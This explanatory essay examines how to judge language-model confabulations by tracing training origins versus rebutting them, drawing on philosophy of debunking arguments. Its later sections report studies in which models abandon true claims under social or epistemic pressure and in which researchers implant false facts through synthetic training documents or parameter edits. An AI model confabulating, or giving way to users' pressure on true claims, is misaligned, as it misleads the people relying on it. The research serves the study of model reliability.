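# Evaluating language model confabulations by tracing their training origins

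## What a confabulation is and two ways to judge one

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its sentences read equally well whether they are true or false. A confabulation is a false claim that the model states as fact, without evidence of intent to deceive. Most people call this "hallucination", and many researchers use the two words interchangeably. One reason to prefer "confabulation", according to *Confabulation* (2024), is that "hallucination" suggests the program has sensory experiences.

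In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

An evaluator can judge an answer like that in two ways. One is rebuttal, which means giving reasons or evidence against the claim without asking how the model came to make it. The other is to reconstruct the claim's training origin, meaning the documents, gaps in the documents, examples or rewards that led the model to make it.

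### The word and its neighbours

"Confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story, and was a clinical term before it was used in computing. *Cerebral localization of higher functions* recounts that between 1887 and 1891 the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described heavy drinkers who forgot recent events within moments and produced "pseudo-reminiscences" instead. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, Kopelman (2023) describes a 61-year-old man in a London hospital in the early 2000s who gave the year as 1976 and said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before. He had done that job thirty years earlier. Such displacement is typical of one severe form of the disorder, in which patients act on their false ideas. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, writes that one can mostly trace those ideas back to real experiences.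 So clinicians were looking for the origins of confabulations long before anyone did so with software, though the analogy is loose because a language model has no past life to remember wrongly.

A person who confabulates is sincere, unlike a person who lies. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been thirty years. When asked how he then came to have four children, he said they were adopted. He was filling a gap with whatever seemed plausible, and he believed his answer. Nobody can confirm a model's sincerity in this way, so the definition requires only that there be no evidence of intent to deceive. Such evidence might be a written chain of reasoning in which the model works out the right date and then decides to give a different one.

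A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, call this a failure of faithfulness and distinguish it from failures of factuality, which come from what the model learned in training. An answer can be unfaithful but true, as when a user pastes in an obituary with a misprinted date and the model gives the correct one. The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. Air Canada was held legally responsible for a chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement refund under a rule that did not exist, and Brink and colleagues argue that the airline would have benefited from knowing whether its chatbot's answers came from the official policy or from somewhere else.

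Common errors are harder to classify. A model that repeats a popular misconception states a falsehood without hedging or deceit, so it meets the definition given above. But the model learned the misconception from people who wrote it down many times, whereas it could state that Kalai's birthday falls on 15 June even if nobody had ever written that. Some researchers therefore exclude common errors from the start. This is a problem for anyone who wants to trace origins, because they would need to know whether some document contains the falsehood before doing the tracing meant to find that out.

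A model that picks birthdays at random will sometimes guess correctly. Under the definition used here, that guess is not a confabulation because it is true. Some philosophers of clinical confabulation do not require the claim to be false. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation as a claim without proper grounds, which may be true by accident. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, goes further and defines false remembering by its causal history. On Bernecker's account, a patient with no access to his own biography is confabulating even if he happens to give his correct age when asked. For language models, it is less confusing to keep falsity in the definition and treat the lucky guess as a separate defect, a true claim that the model had no good basis for making.

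Researchers also disagree about what counts as a confabulation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve the word for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the program's random draws). In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly identifies the molecular target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes doesn't. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for nearly the opposite, a confident error that rewording the question or changing the settings never corrects. The wrong sotorasib answer is a confabulation by the 2024 definition but not by the 2026 one, because some attempts were right; Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic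 illusion". Kalai's three birthdays could well meet both definitions, since they were different each time and never correct. The broader definition includes all of these cases, and how an error changes when the question is repeated can then be a clue to where it came from.

Because of the condition about doubt, the amount of confabulation an evaluator finds depends heavily on whether the prompt gives the model the option to admit uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small open models on trivia and other factual questions, and at first classed 36% of the questions the models got wrong as confabulations in their sense. When they added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the figure dropped to 4%, and admissions of uncertainty accounted for almost all of the difference. Offering that option doesn't always prevent confabulation, since DeepSeek-V3 had it and still gave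 three birthdays.

### How a model is trained

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), for example, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers.

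Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters (or weights), which are numbers, often billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so when a document contains an error, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts the error.

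The gradient records, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if one changed that parameter slightly. Training then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}$$

θ stands for the parameters, 𝓛 for the loss, ∇ for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples because the full set is far too large. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment in this process.

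Developers do all this in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a good illustration because its developers published the data and the intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a sequence that is fairly typical:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, in this case up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Shorter rounds follow, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The product is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer anyone. Given a question, it may carry on with another question, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, because questions in documents often come in runs.
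2. Next come example answers, a stage that developers call supervised fine-tuning. The model goes on predicting the next token, now on a much smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well.
3. In preference training, the developers take pairs of answers to one prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the parameters so that the better answer gains probability relative to the worse.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback from "verifiable" rewards, which suit tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

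Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. The order of its stages varies. The developers of Apertus 1.5, another open model, ran reinforcement learning before preference training. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models from four developers, but only three had a checkpoint available from each post-training stage to show which stage had caused a change. For most commercial models, outsiders can get neither the training data nor the checkpoints.

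### One wrong birthday, examined twice

Suppose a user asks a model for the birth date of Elias Varnholt, a provincial nineteenth-century bridge engineer invented for this example. The model replies, without hedging, that it was 14 March 1821.

A critic can rebut this claim by checking the archive. The parish register records Varnholt's baptism in November 1819, sixteen months before his supposed birth, which disproves the claim. An obituary giving his age or an apprenticeship contract from 1833 would be weaker evidence of the same kind. The critic might also ask the model for its source and check whether the cited book exists. None of this depends on the claim having come from a language model, and the register would be equally strong evidence against the same claim in a schoolbook.

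An investigator of origins starts by searching the training data for documents that mention Varnholt. The explanation for the error depends largely on what those documents contain. Perhaps a local-history website gives the date as 14 March 1821, and the model has repeated the website's mistake. Perhaps Varnholt's younger brother was born on that date, and the model has mixed them up. The corpus might even contain the correct date. That would not be very surprising, since Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that models chose the wrong scientist to fit a description even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Or the corpus may contain nothing about Varnholt's birth, and the model has filled the gap with a date.

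The investigator would then compare the stages of training. The base checkpoint might spread its probability thinly over hundreds of dates, while the model trained on the example answers might produce one date in a crisp sentence. If so, the investigator would check whether any of the examples showed an assistant declining to answer, and whether the later rewards treated "I don't know" any better than a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, and that models learn to guess as a result.

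The investigator still has not established when Varnholt was born, because 14 March could be right by luck even if the search finds nothing.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Most people first want to know whether the answer is false, which they can find out by checking the register. The answer's origin can make falsehood more or less likely, but the fact that the model had no document to go on does not by itself show that the date is wrong.

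A separate question is whether the model's statement gave anyone a reason to believe the claim. If the register had confirmed 14 March 1821 but the model had made the date up, the claim would be true, and a reader who trusted it would have been lucky. If the date had instead come from a careful biographical dictionary with a single misprint, the claim would be false, but the reader would still have had some reason to believe it, as a reader of the dictionary would. The claim's origin therefore bears directly on this question. Philosophers use the term "debunking arguments" for attempts to discredit a claim by showing that the process behind it does not track the truth.

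An evaluator deciding whether to deploy the model cares less about Varnholt than about whether the model will make such claims again. It might repeat the same wrong date when asked again, or give wrong dates for other people, and it can do one without the other. If the error came from a misprinted source, the evaluator should expect the model to keep giving 14 March 1821, but can infer little about its answers on other engineers. If the error came from a gap in the training data, the date may change from one attempt to the next, and the model is likely to have trouble with any figure as obscure as Varnholt. The parish register doesn't help with these predictions, because it is evidence about only one man.

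Last, a developer will ask whether the cause can be removed. Correcting an answer is easier, but it leaves the cause in place. Kim and colleagues re-tested methods that give a model outside information when it seems to be wrong. These methods corrected only about a fifth of the confabulations (in Kim and colleagues' sense) that they detected, and even successful corrections left the model's parameters unchanged. Removing the cause means changing the training. If the cause is a misprint, the developer can fix or delete the page and retrain, provided that no other page has copied it. If the cause is a gap in the training data, there is no page to fix or delete. The developer could add a document about Varnholt, but the problem would remain for every other forgotten engineer. Alternatively, the developer could change the example answers and rewards so that the model more often declines to give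 a date, at the risk that it will also decline when it would have been right.

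## What the origin of a claim can show about its truth

Suppose an investigator searches the training data and finds no birth date for Elias Varnholt, the invented bridge engineer whose birth a model placed on 14 March 1821. A reader who believed the date only because the model gave it should now stop believing it. The argument for this has three premises, in which p stands for the claim and T for the training process behind it:

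1. The model asserts p because of T.
2. T would have led the model to assert p whether or not p was true.
3. If so, the assertion is no evidence for p.

The conclusion is that the model's assertion gives nobody a reason to believe p. It does not follow that p is false.

Premise 1 is a historical finding, and the word "because" makes it hard to establish. Kahane observes in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) that the full causal history of any belief includes things that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. On Kahane's account, T must explain the assertion fully enough to rule out any contribution from something that tracks the truth.

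Premise 3 follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If A is the event that the model asserts p, then

$$\frac{P(p \mid A)}{P(\text{not-}p \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid p)}{P(A \mid \text{not-}p)} \times \frac{P(p)}{P(\text{not-}p)}$$

The left side gives the odds on p after hearing the model assert it, and the last fraction gives the odds before. If the model was equally likely to assert p whether p was true or false, the middle fraction equals 1 and hearing the assertion leaves the odds unchanged. Stated this way, premise 2 also covers a model that draws its answers at random and might have given another date on another attempt.

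A claim may already be very unlikely before a model makes it. A reader who knows the year of Varnholt's birth but not the day should give 14 March a probability of about 1 in 365, and should return to that figure on learning that the model guessed. The date is then almost certainly wrong, but only because the year has so many other days. A pure guess about whether Varnholt outlived his brother might have had an even chance of being right.

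### Rebutting and undercutting

The American philosopher John Pollock worked out the distinction this argument rests on. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock explains that most everyday reasoning is defeasible, which means that new information can oblige people to withdraw a conclusion while they keep all the premises. He calls such information a defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Defeasible Reasoning* dates his work on the theory from 1967 onwards.

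In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. His remark is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it attacks the step from "Herbert says so" to "it is so" without giving any evidence about swans, so Herbert may still be right by accident.

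A model that gives Varnholt's birthday is in Herbert's position, and an investigator who finds that the model had no evidence for the date is in Simon's. The parish register, which records the baptism in 1819, is a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the model's claim is false.

Undercutting can still change what people ought to believe about the world, because it can restore a conclusion that the discredited source had given them reason to reject. Once Simon has spoken, the listener can go back to thinking that all swans are white. Likewise, if a local historian gives one date and a model gives another, a reader may be unsure which to accept. Showing that the model guessed removes that reason to doubt the historian's date.

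Tracing a claim's origin usually yields undercutting defeaters, and arguing against the claim usually yields rebutting ones, but both have exceptions. A critic can undercut a claim without learning anything about training, for example by finding that a book the model cited does not exist. And if an investigator finds that 14 March 1821 was the birthday of Varnholt's younger brother, they learn both where the model probably got the date and that it is wrong for Varnholt.

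### The argument's history in philosophy

Philosophers have made debunking arguments against beliefs about morality, mathematics, colour, religion and the flow of time. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds the same two premises in all of them. The explanatory premise is that the facts in some area are not suitably connected with people's beliefs about it, and the epistemic premise is that the lack of such a connection undermines those beliefs. Korman stresses that the beliefs might still be entirely accurate by chance.

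The best-known modern example is Street (2006), *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, which starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people judge to be good. Creatures that saw danger as attractive, or their offspring as enemies, would have left few descendants. Street then poses a dilemma for realists, who hold that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection had no relation to those truths, most of our judgements are probably wrong, since only chance would have made them true. Realists could instead claim that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, but Street considers this a poor scientific hypothesis.

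Street argues against realism about value, and people who think that values depend on human attitudes can avoid the dilemma. That reply doesn't work for a claim about Varnholt's birthday, because nobody thinks the date depends on people's attitudes.

In Kahane's simpler statement of the general form, a person's belief is unjustified if the process that explains it is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. His plainest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once they realise this, they can't reasonably go on believing the result.

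If a model made up a date, the fact that the model stated it is no reason to believe it. This reasoning is easy to confuse with the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. It would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that the date is false because the model made it up. Kahane's example is a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation had their source in a painful skin disease. Even if they did, a critic who wants to show that Marx was wrong has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave.

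*An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (Korman and Locke, 2021) contains the closest philosophical parallel to a confabulating model. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then learns that the author has never been there, read anything about the country, or spoken to anyone who has visited, and invented the contents to publish a book. She should give up her belief about the butterflies, although she has learned nothing about which butterflies live in Namibia. A confabulating model's user is in Nysha's position, whether or not the model believes anything.

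### What "whether or not p was true" means

Premise 2 is partly about a situation that may never have arisen, so an investigator needs a way to test it. The usual test comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who proposed in 1981 that people know something only if their belief is sensitive to the truth. *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked* (Stamatiadis-Bréhier, 2025) defines a belief that p as sensitive if, had p been false, the person would not still have believed it using the method they actually used. An assertion that satisfies premise 2 fails this test.

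The clause about method matters when a model could have reached the same answer in a different way. Suppose a model learns Varnholt's true birthday from a transcript of the register. Had he been born on another day, the transcriber might have skipped the entry, and the model might have guessed the date it gives now. That possibility does not count against the model's actual answer, because the model did not get it by guessing.

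Sensitivity is too strict a test for predictions. In another of Korman and Locke's cases, Sonny believes that the Sun will rise tomorrow. He is obviously entitled to this belief, even though tomorrow's sunrise did not cause it and he would still hold it if the Sun were not going to rise.

Mathematical claims raise the opposite problem. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because he remembers a mathematician telling him that it had been proved. He then learns that his informant was one of Fermat's descendants, who know nothing about any proof and spread the story for profit. He should stop relying on what he heard. But it does not help an investigator to ask what Fred would have believed if the theorem were false, because a mathematical truth could not have been false. Korman and Locke use the case to argue against a related test called safety, which a belief passes if the believer could not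 easily have been mistaken. From Fred's point of view, his belief passes, since the theorem could not have been false and the descendants always reach their targets.

Korman and Locke conclude that the missing element is an explanatory connection between the belief and the facts. They reject several definitions of this connection and defend a refined version of the idea that the facts which explain a belief must support it. Past sunrises explain Sonny's belief and are good evidence for it, whereas the family's hope of profit that explains Fred's belief is not evidence for it.

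For claims about birthdays, these tests mostly give the same answer, and the sensitivity test is the easiest to apply. When a model states a theorem or a forecast, it is better to ask whether anything in the training that produced the claim bears on its truth.

### Three hard cases

The first case is a lucky guess, where the register confirms the model's date of 14 March 1821. The premises still hold, so the model's assertion is still no evidence for the date. Repeating the same date every time does not make it evidence, because the model would have repeated 14 March just as steadily if the register had listed 9 June.

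Now suppose the model learned the correct date from a local-history website full of mistakes. Whether premise 2 is true depends on how the website's author got this date, not on how reliable the site is overall. If the author invented birthdays, as Nysha's author invented butterflies, the page would have given 14 March whatever the real birthday was, and the argument succeeds. If the author copied this date from the register and was careless elsewhere, a different birthday would have led to a different date on the page and a different answer from the model, so premise 2 is false and the argument fails.

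Often nobody can find out which of these happened, so the reader can judge the claim only by the website's record. Even a website with a bad record can provide some evidence. Suppose it gets one birthday in ten right and its errors are spread evenly over the other days of the year. If it lists 14 March, the probability of that date rises from about 0.3% to 10%. The date is then about 36 times as likely as before, though still probably wrong.

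The third case is a false claim from a good source. A careful survey of historic bridges, published in 2015, reported that Varnholt's last bridge was open to traffic. The county demolished the bridge in 2022, but the model, trained on the survey, states that it is still open. The model's answer is sensitive to the state of the bridge in 2015, since the survey would have had a different entry for a closed bridge, but not to anything that happened afterwards. An investigator can therefore only partly debunk the claim. It is still evidence that the bridge was open in 2015, and open bridges usually stay open for years.

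Pollock treats this last step, from "it was so" to "it is still so", as a basic form of defeasible reasoning, which he calls temporal projection. Learning the survey's age weakens the step more when such facts change quickly. A survey from 2015 would be good evidence about a bridge but poor evidence about a bus timetable. The reader needs a rebutting defeater, such as a demolition notice, to learn that the bridge is gone.

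### Every output has a training origin

Everything a model states comes from its training, including the boiling point of water. If that were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit every claim the model makes, including the true ones. One experiment has used the remark "You only learned this from data" to challenge true beliefs.

Human beliefs raise the same problem. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford over Harvard in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction about meaning that Harvard students tended to reject, though both groups had heard the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. Everyone's beliefs have some influences of this kind, so if all of them undermined belief, hardly anyone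 could reasonably believe anything. But some must undermine it, because people who discover that they were hypnotised into a belief have reason to doubt it.

The reply is that premise 2 has to separate good origins from bad ones, because some origins are themselves grounds for belief. In White's *You just believe that because* (2010), the narrator's memory both causes and justifies the belief that Tom's baby is a boy. Stamatiadis-Bréhier makes a similar point with conspiracy theories. Antisemites fabricated the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, and that history discredits the conspiracy theory it contains, whereas the journalism that exposed Watergate counts in favour of what it reported. Similarly, finding that a model took Varnholt's birthday from an accurate copy of the register would make the date more credible.

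Vavova proposes that an influence matters to the extent that it gives someone good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines a volunteer who reads some data and becomes convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to make half the volunteers misread the data. Anyone might conceivably have been manipulated, but this volunteer now has a 50% chance of having been. Similarly, a reader already knows that the model could be wrong, but evidence that the training data contain no date for Varnholt gives the reader a specific reason to think that this answer had no basis.

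According to Vavova, White argues that worries about a belief's origin really come from disagreement with other people. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but the beliefs would still be suspect. Her answer also applies to checking one language model against another. Five models trained on the same mistaken website may all give the same wrong birthday, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the website itself.

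A harder version of the objection concerns how broadly to describe T. "Training on a large amount of text" produces both true and false claims, so on that description nearly every claim looks equally doubtful. "Whatever made this model give this date for this man" is so narrow that there are no other cases to judge it by. Stamatiadis-Bréhier faces the same difficulty with "believing a trusted source", which describes both a scientist who relies on a colleague and someone raised to trust a neo-Nazi leader. He responds by describing the method more finely, using marks of real expertise such as a good track record. An investigator of models could likewise describe T as "copying dates from this website" or "answering questions about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus". These descriptions are narrow enough for the investigator to distinguish good origins from bad, and broad enough to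 cover other checkable answers. Choosing one still takes judgement, and reasonable investigators could choose differently.

### Arguments about whether models have minds

Arguments from training are already common in the debate over whether language models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* by Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examines whether people are ever right to attribute beliefs, understanding or consciousness to a model. It does not assess whether models' factual claims are true, and it mentions hallucinations only in passing, as a possible parallel to the false memories that psychologists can induce with lists of related words. Its verdict therefore does not carry over to claims about birthdays, though its analysis of the arguments is useful.

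Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of argument that use a model's causal history against attributing a mental state to it. In superfluity arguments, the mental state isn't needed to explain the model's behavior. One such argument is that a model trained on human descriptions of experience would produce similar descriptions even if it had no experiences, so its reports are not evidence of consciousness. In exclusion arguments, the model's history rules the mental state out. For example, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

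A superfluity argument works only if the training explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second, and is also the better explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is harder to show than many critics realise. "It is only predicting the next token" does not obviously compete with "it is reasoning", because completing a syllogism about Socrates is both a prediction and a reasoning task. The next-token explanation also fits any output, so it doesn't help predict what a model will do next. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that reports of conscious experience may be an exception, since the training data could plausibly explain those completely.

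Exclusion arguments face other difficulties, because their proponents must show that a model lacks something, such as any representation of the reader's state of mind, and must also defend a contested theory of what minds require. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither kind of argument is decisive. They argue that people may sometimes attribute beliefs and desires to models, in an undemanding sense of those words, but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

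The test of competition also helps with factual claims. Suppose a model gives a date for Varnholt's birth because a website gave it. If the website's author copied the date from the register, then the model also gave that date because Varnholt was born on it. The birth led to the entry in the register, the entry to the web page, and the page to the model's answer. The two explanations compete only if that chain is broken somewhere. So an investigator who has found the web page has not yet debunked the date, and still needs to know where the page got it.

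Factual claims are in one respect easier to investigate than claims about machine minds, because everyone agrees on what it would take for a document to give Varnholt's birthday, but not on what would count as having a mind.

### Other evidence for the same claim

Debunking an assertion by its origin does not weaken independent evidence for it. In Pollock's theory, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. Korman and Locke likewise say that a defeater applies to a belief on its current grounds, and that someone with other good grounds can go on believing. A reader who has seen Varnholt's birthday in a reliable biography can still believe it after learning that the model guessed it.

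This limits the argument without refuting it, since the argument concerns only how much evidence the model's assertion provides. In practice, it is hard to establish that the other evidence is independent. Kahane raises a version of this problem in ethics, where a general principle can't rescue a discredited intuition if someone arrived at the principle by reflecting on that same intuition. Similarly, a user who doubts a model's date might ask the model to justify it and receive a plausible paragraph about the family's move to a new parish that spring. If the model generated the paragraph to fit the date, the user has gained no evidence. A second website also adds no evidence if it copied the first, or if someone wrote it with the model's help.

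Kahane also asks why anyone who has lost their reason for believing something would look for another justification. The question is fair for moral intuitions, because there may be nothing else to consult. But a user who asks a model for someone's birthday still wants to know the date after the answer is debunked, and may be able to check a register. Debunking therefore matters most to the reader when the records are lost or closed, because the model's answer may then be all that anyone has.

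### Whether premise 2 assumes the answer

An investigator may seem to need to know whether p is true before saying that a model would have asserted p either way. If so, the argument would be useless to anyone still trying to find out whether p is true.

Philosophers disagree about how far a debunker may rely on the claim in question. Vavova requires the assessment to be independent of the belief under suspicion and of the evidence that led to it, so the volunteer cannot reason "pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so luckily they didn't manipulate me". Korman and Locke object that forbidding any appeal to the claim assumes that the belief has already been defeated. They would let the believer use the claim, and then ask whether the believer is still entitled to think that the belief and the facts are properly connected. Nysha can suppose that there are monarchs in Namibia, but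 she will still find nothing to connect them with an author who had no contact with the place.

Some defenders of moral belief say that our beliefs need no connection to the moral facts. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, describe this as the dominant reply to evolutionary debunking. In one version, described in Korman's survey, defenders admit that accurate moral beliefs would be a great coincidence but insist that the coincidence happened. People do sometimes have good evidence of coincidences. For example, a teacher whose class list shows thirty students called Sam should believe the list. But the list is independent evidence, and a model has nothing comparable to support its guess about Varnholt.

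An investigator can also avoid the difficulty by arguing from both possibilities. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, does this in defence of realism, assuming first that a certain normative claim is true and then that it is false, and concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to realists' worries in either case. With a guessed birthday, the same procedure favours the debunker. If Varnholt was born on 14 March 1821, the model was right by luck, because no training document gave the date. If he was not, the model gave the date anyway, with no document to correct it. The investigator can accept premise 2 without deciding which case is true, because the training data has the same gap in both.

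This works less well when the model copied the date from a web page. How the page's author worked determines whether the page would have given a different date if Varnholt had been born on another day, and the model's training data may hold no trace of the author's method. The investigator could write to the author or look for a footnote that cites the register. Failing that, they could compare the page's other birthdays with parish records, which requires knowing whether those other dates are true but not when Varnholt was born.

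## What argument against a claim can show

Learning that a model guessed Elias Varnholt's birthday as 14 March 1821 removes a reason to believe that date but doesn't show that it is wrong. A critic who hopes to do more might produce outside evidence, such as the parish register, or catch the model contradicting itself. The critic might also keep objecting until the model withdraws the date or a person judging the dispute stops believing it. People call all of these rebuttal, but they establish different things.

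### Evidence from outside the model

A critic with a decisive outside source can show that a claim is false without knowing anything about the model's training. The 1819 baptism entry rules out a birth in 1821, provided that it is for the right Varnholt and the clerk wrote the correct year. If the critic only wants to know whether the date is wrong and can check the register, reconstructing the training origin is a waste of effort.

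A critic can use a record of the fact only if somebody made one, it survived, and the critic finds it. Many births left no surviving record, so a search that turns up nothing is weak evidence either way.

Outside evidence also affects how well people judge a model's later claims. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without those answers, they followed the always-right chatbot 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as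 no real difference. Being able to question the chatbot for up to five minutes about each problem didn't help participants tell the two apart.

### Contradictions in the model's answers

Suppose the model says that Varnholt was born in March 1821 and, in answer to another question, that he became an apprentice in 1833 at fourteen. The second answer puts his birth in 1818 or 1819, so the critic can tell without consulting an archive that at least one answer is false. DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself more directly when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. A person has only one birthday, so at least two of the dates had to be wrong.

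A contradiction doesn't show which answer to reject. Varnholt's apprenticeship might be invented and the birthday correct. The contradiction does show that the model is unreliable on this subject, so it usually undercuts a claim rather than rebutting it. Consistency doesn't show that a claim is true either, since a model that learned a misprinted date may adjust Varnholt's age at his apprenticeship to fit.

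Critics can also manufacture contradictions. If a user persuades a model to agree that it can't be certain of anything, and then points out that it has just called something certain, the model has contradicted itself. But the best way to resolve this may be to take back the concession and keep the original claim.

### Pressing the model until it gives way

When a model withdraws a claim under challenge, the withdrawal is evidence that the claim is false only if the model withdraws false claims more often than true ones. By Bayes' theorem, a withdrawal multiplies the odds that the claim is false by the rate at which the model withdraws false claims, divided by the rate at which it withdraws true ones. If a model withdraws 60% of its false dates and 50% of its true ones under a standard challenge, a withdrawal raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2. A critic who was 50% confident that a date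 was false should be about 55% confident after the model withdraws it.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, studied how models treat five true claims under pressure: that the Earth is not flat, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. In each conversation, a user stated the opposite of the claim, waited for the model to disagree, and then applied pressure without offering evidence about the claim itself. Some prompts appealed to friendship and trust. Others challenged the model's right to say it knew anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or described its habits of argument. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood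 or explicitly suspended judgement.

Every model gave way to at least one kind of argument. The 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns, and all eight gave way to appeals to their relationship with the user. Several 2026 models resisted those appeals but gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything.

One of those arguments is directly about training origins. The user told the model, "You only output that claim because it appears in your training data." In another prompt, the user added that if the training data had mostly contained the opposite claim, the model would have affirmed that just as steadily. Both remarks may well be correct, but neither is a reason to doubt that the Earth is round. To debunk the claim, the argument would need the premise that the model would have called the Earth round even if it had been flat. But if the Earth had been flat, navigators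 and astronomers would have written different documents, and the model would have learned something else. Because the challenge also works against true claims, a model's yielding to it is not evidence that its claim was false.

Sokol and colleagues counted a model as yielding if it yielded in at least one of the five conversations, and did not report how often each model yielded. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation ended when the model first yielded, so the turn counts are only a rough guide. Because all five claims were true, the experiment cannot show whether models abandon false claims more easily.

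The closest evidence on false claims comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time, by three methods: writing persuasive instructions into the prompt, directly editing the parameters associated with a fact, or continuing training on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

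They then challenged the model in three tests. In the first, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact. In the third, a second model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth over four turns.

When challenged, the model generally abandoned facts implanted by prompting or direct editing. It kept most facts implanted through documents, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. The exceptions were the most absurd facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate test on another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. That model had learned that cakes bake best at 450°F,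 and in one answer it chose that temperature even after noting that 350°F was the common advice.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to instill beliefs as deep as those produced by document training, without retraining the model for every fact. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the relevant fact in a special field of the prompt, so that it would treat whatever appeared in that field as true. For several kinds of question, the results were close to those of document training on the individual fact. But when a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model abandoned facts supplied through the prompt more often than facts learned from documents.

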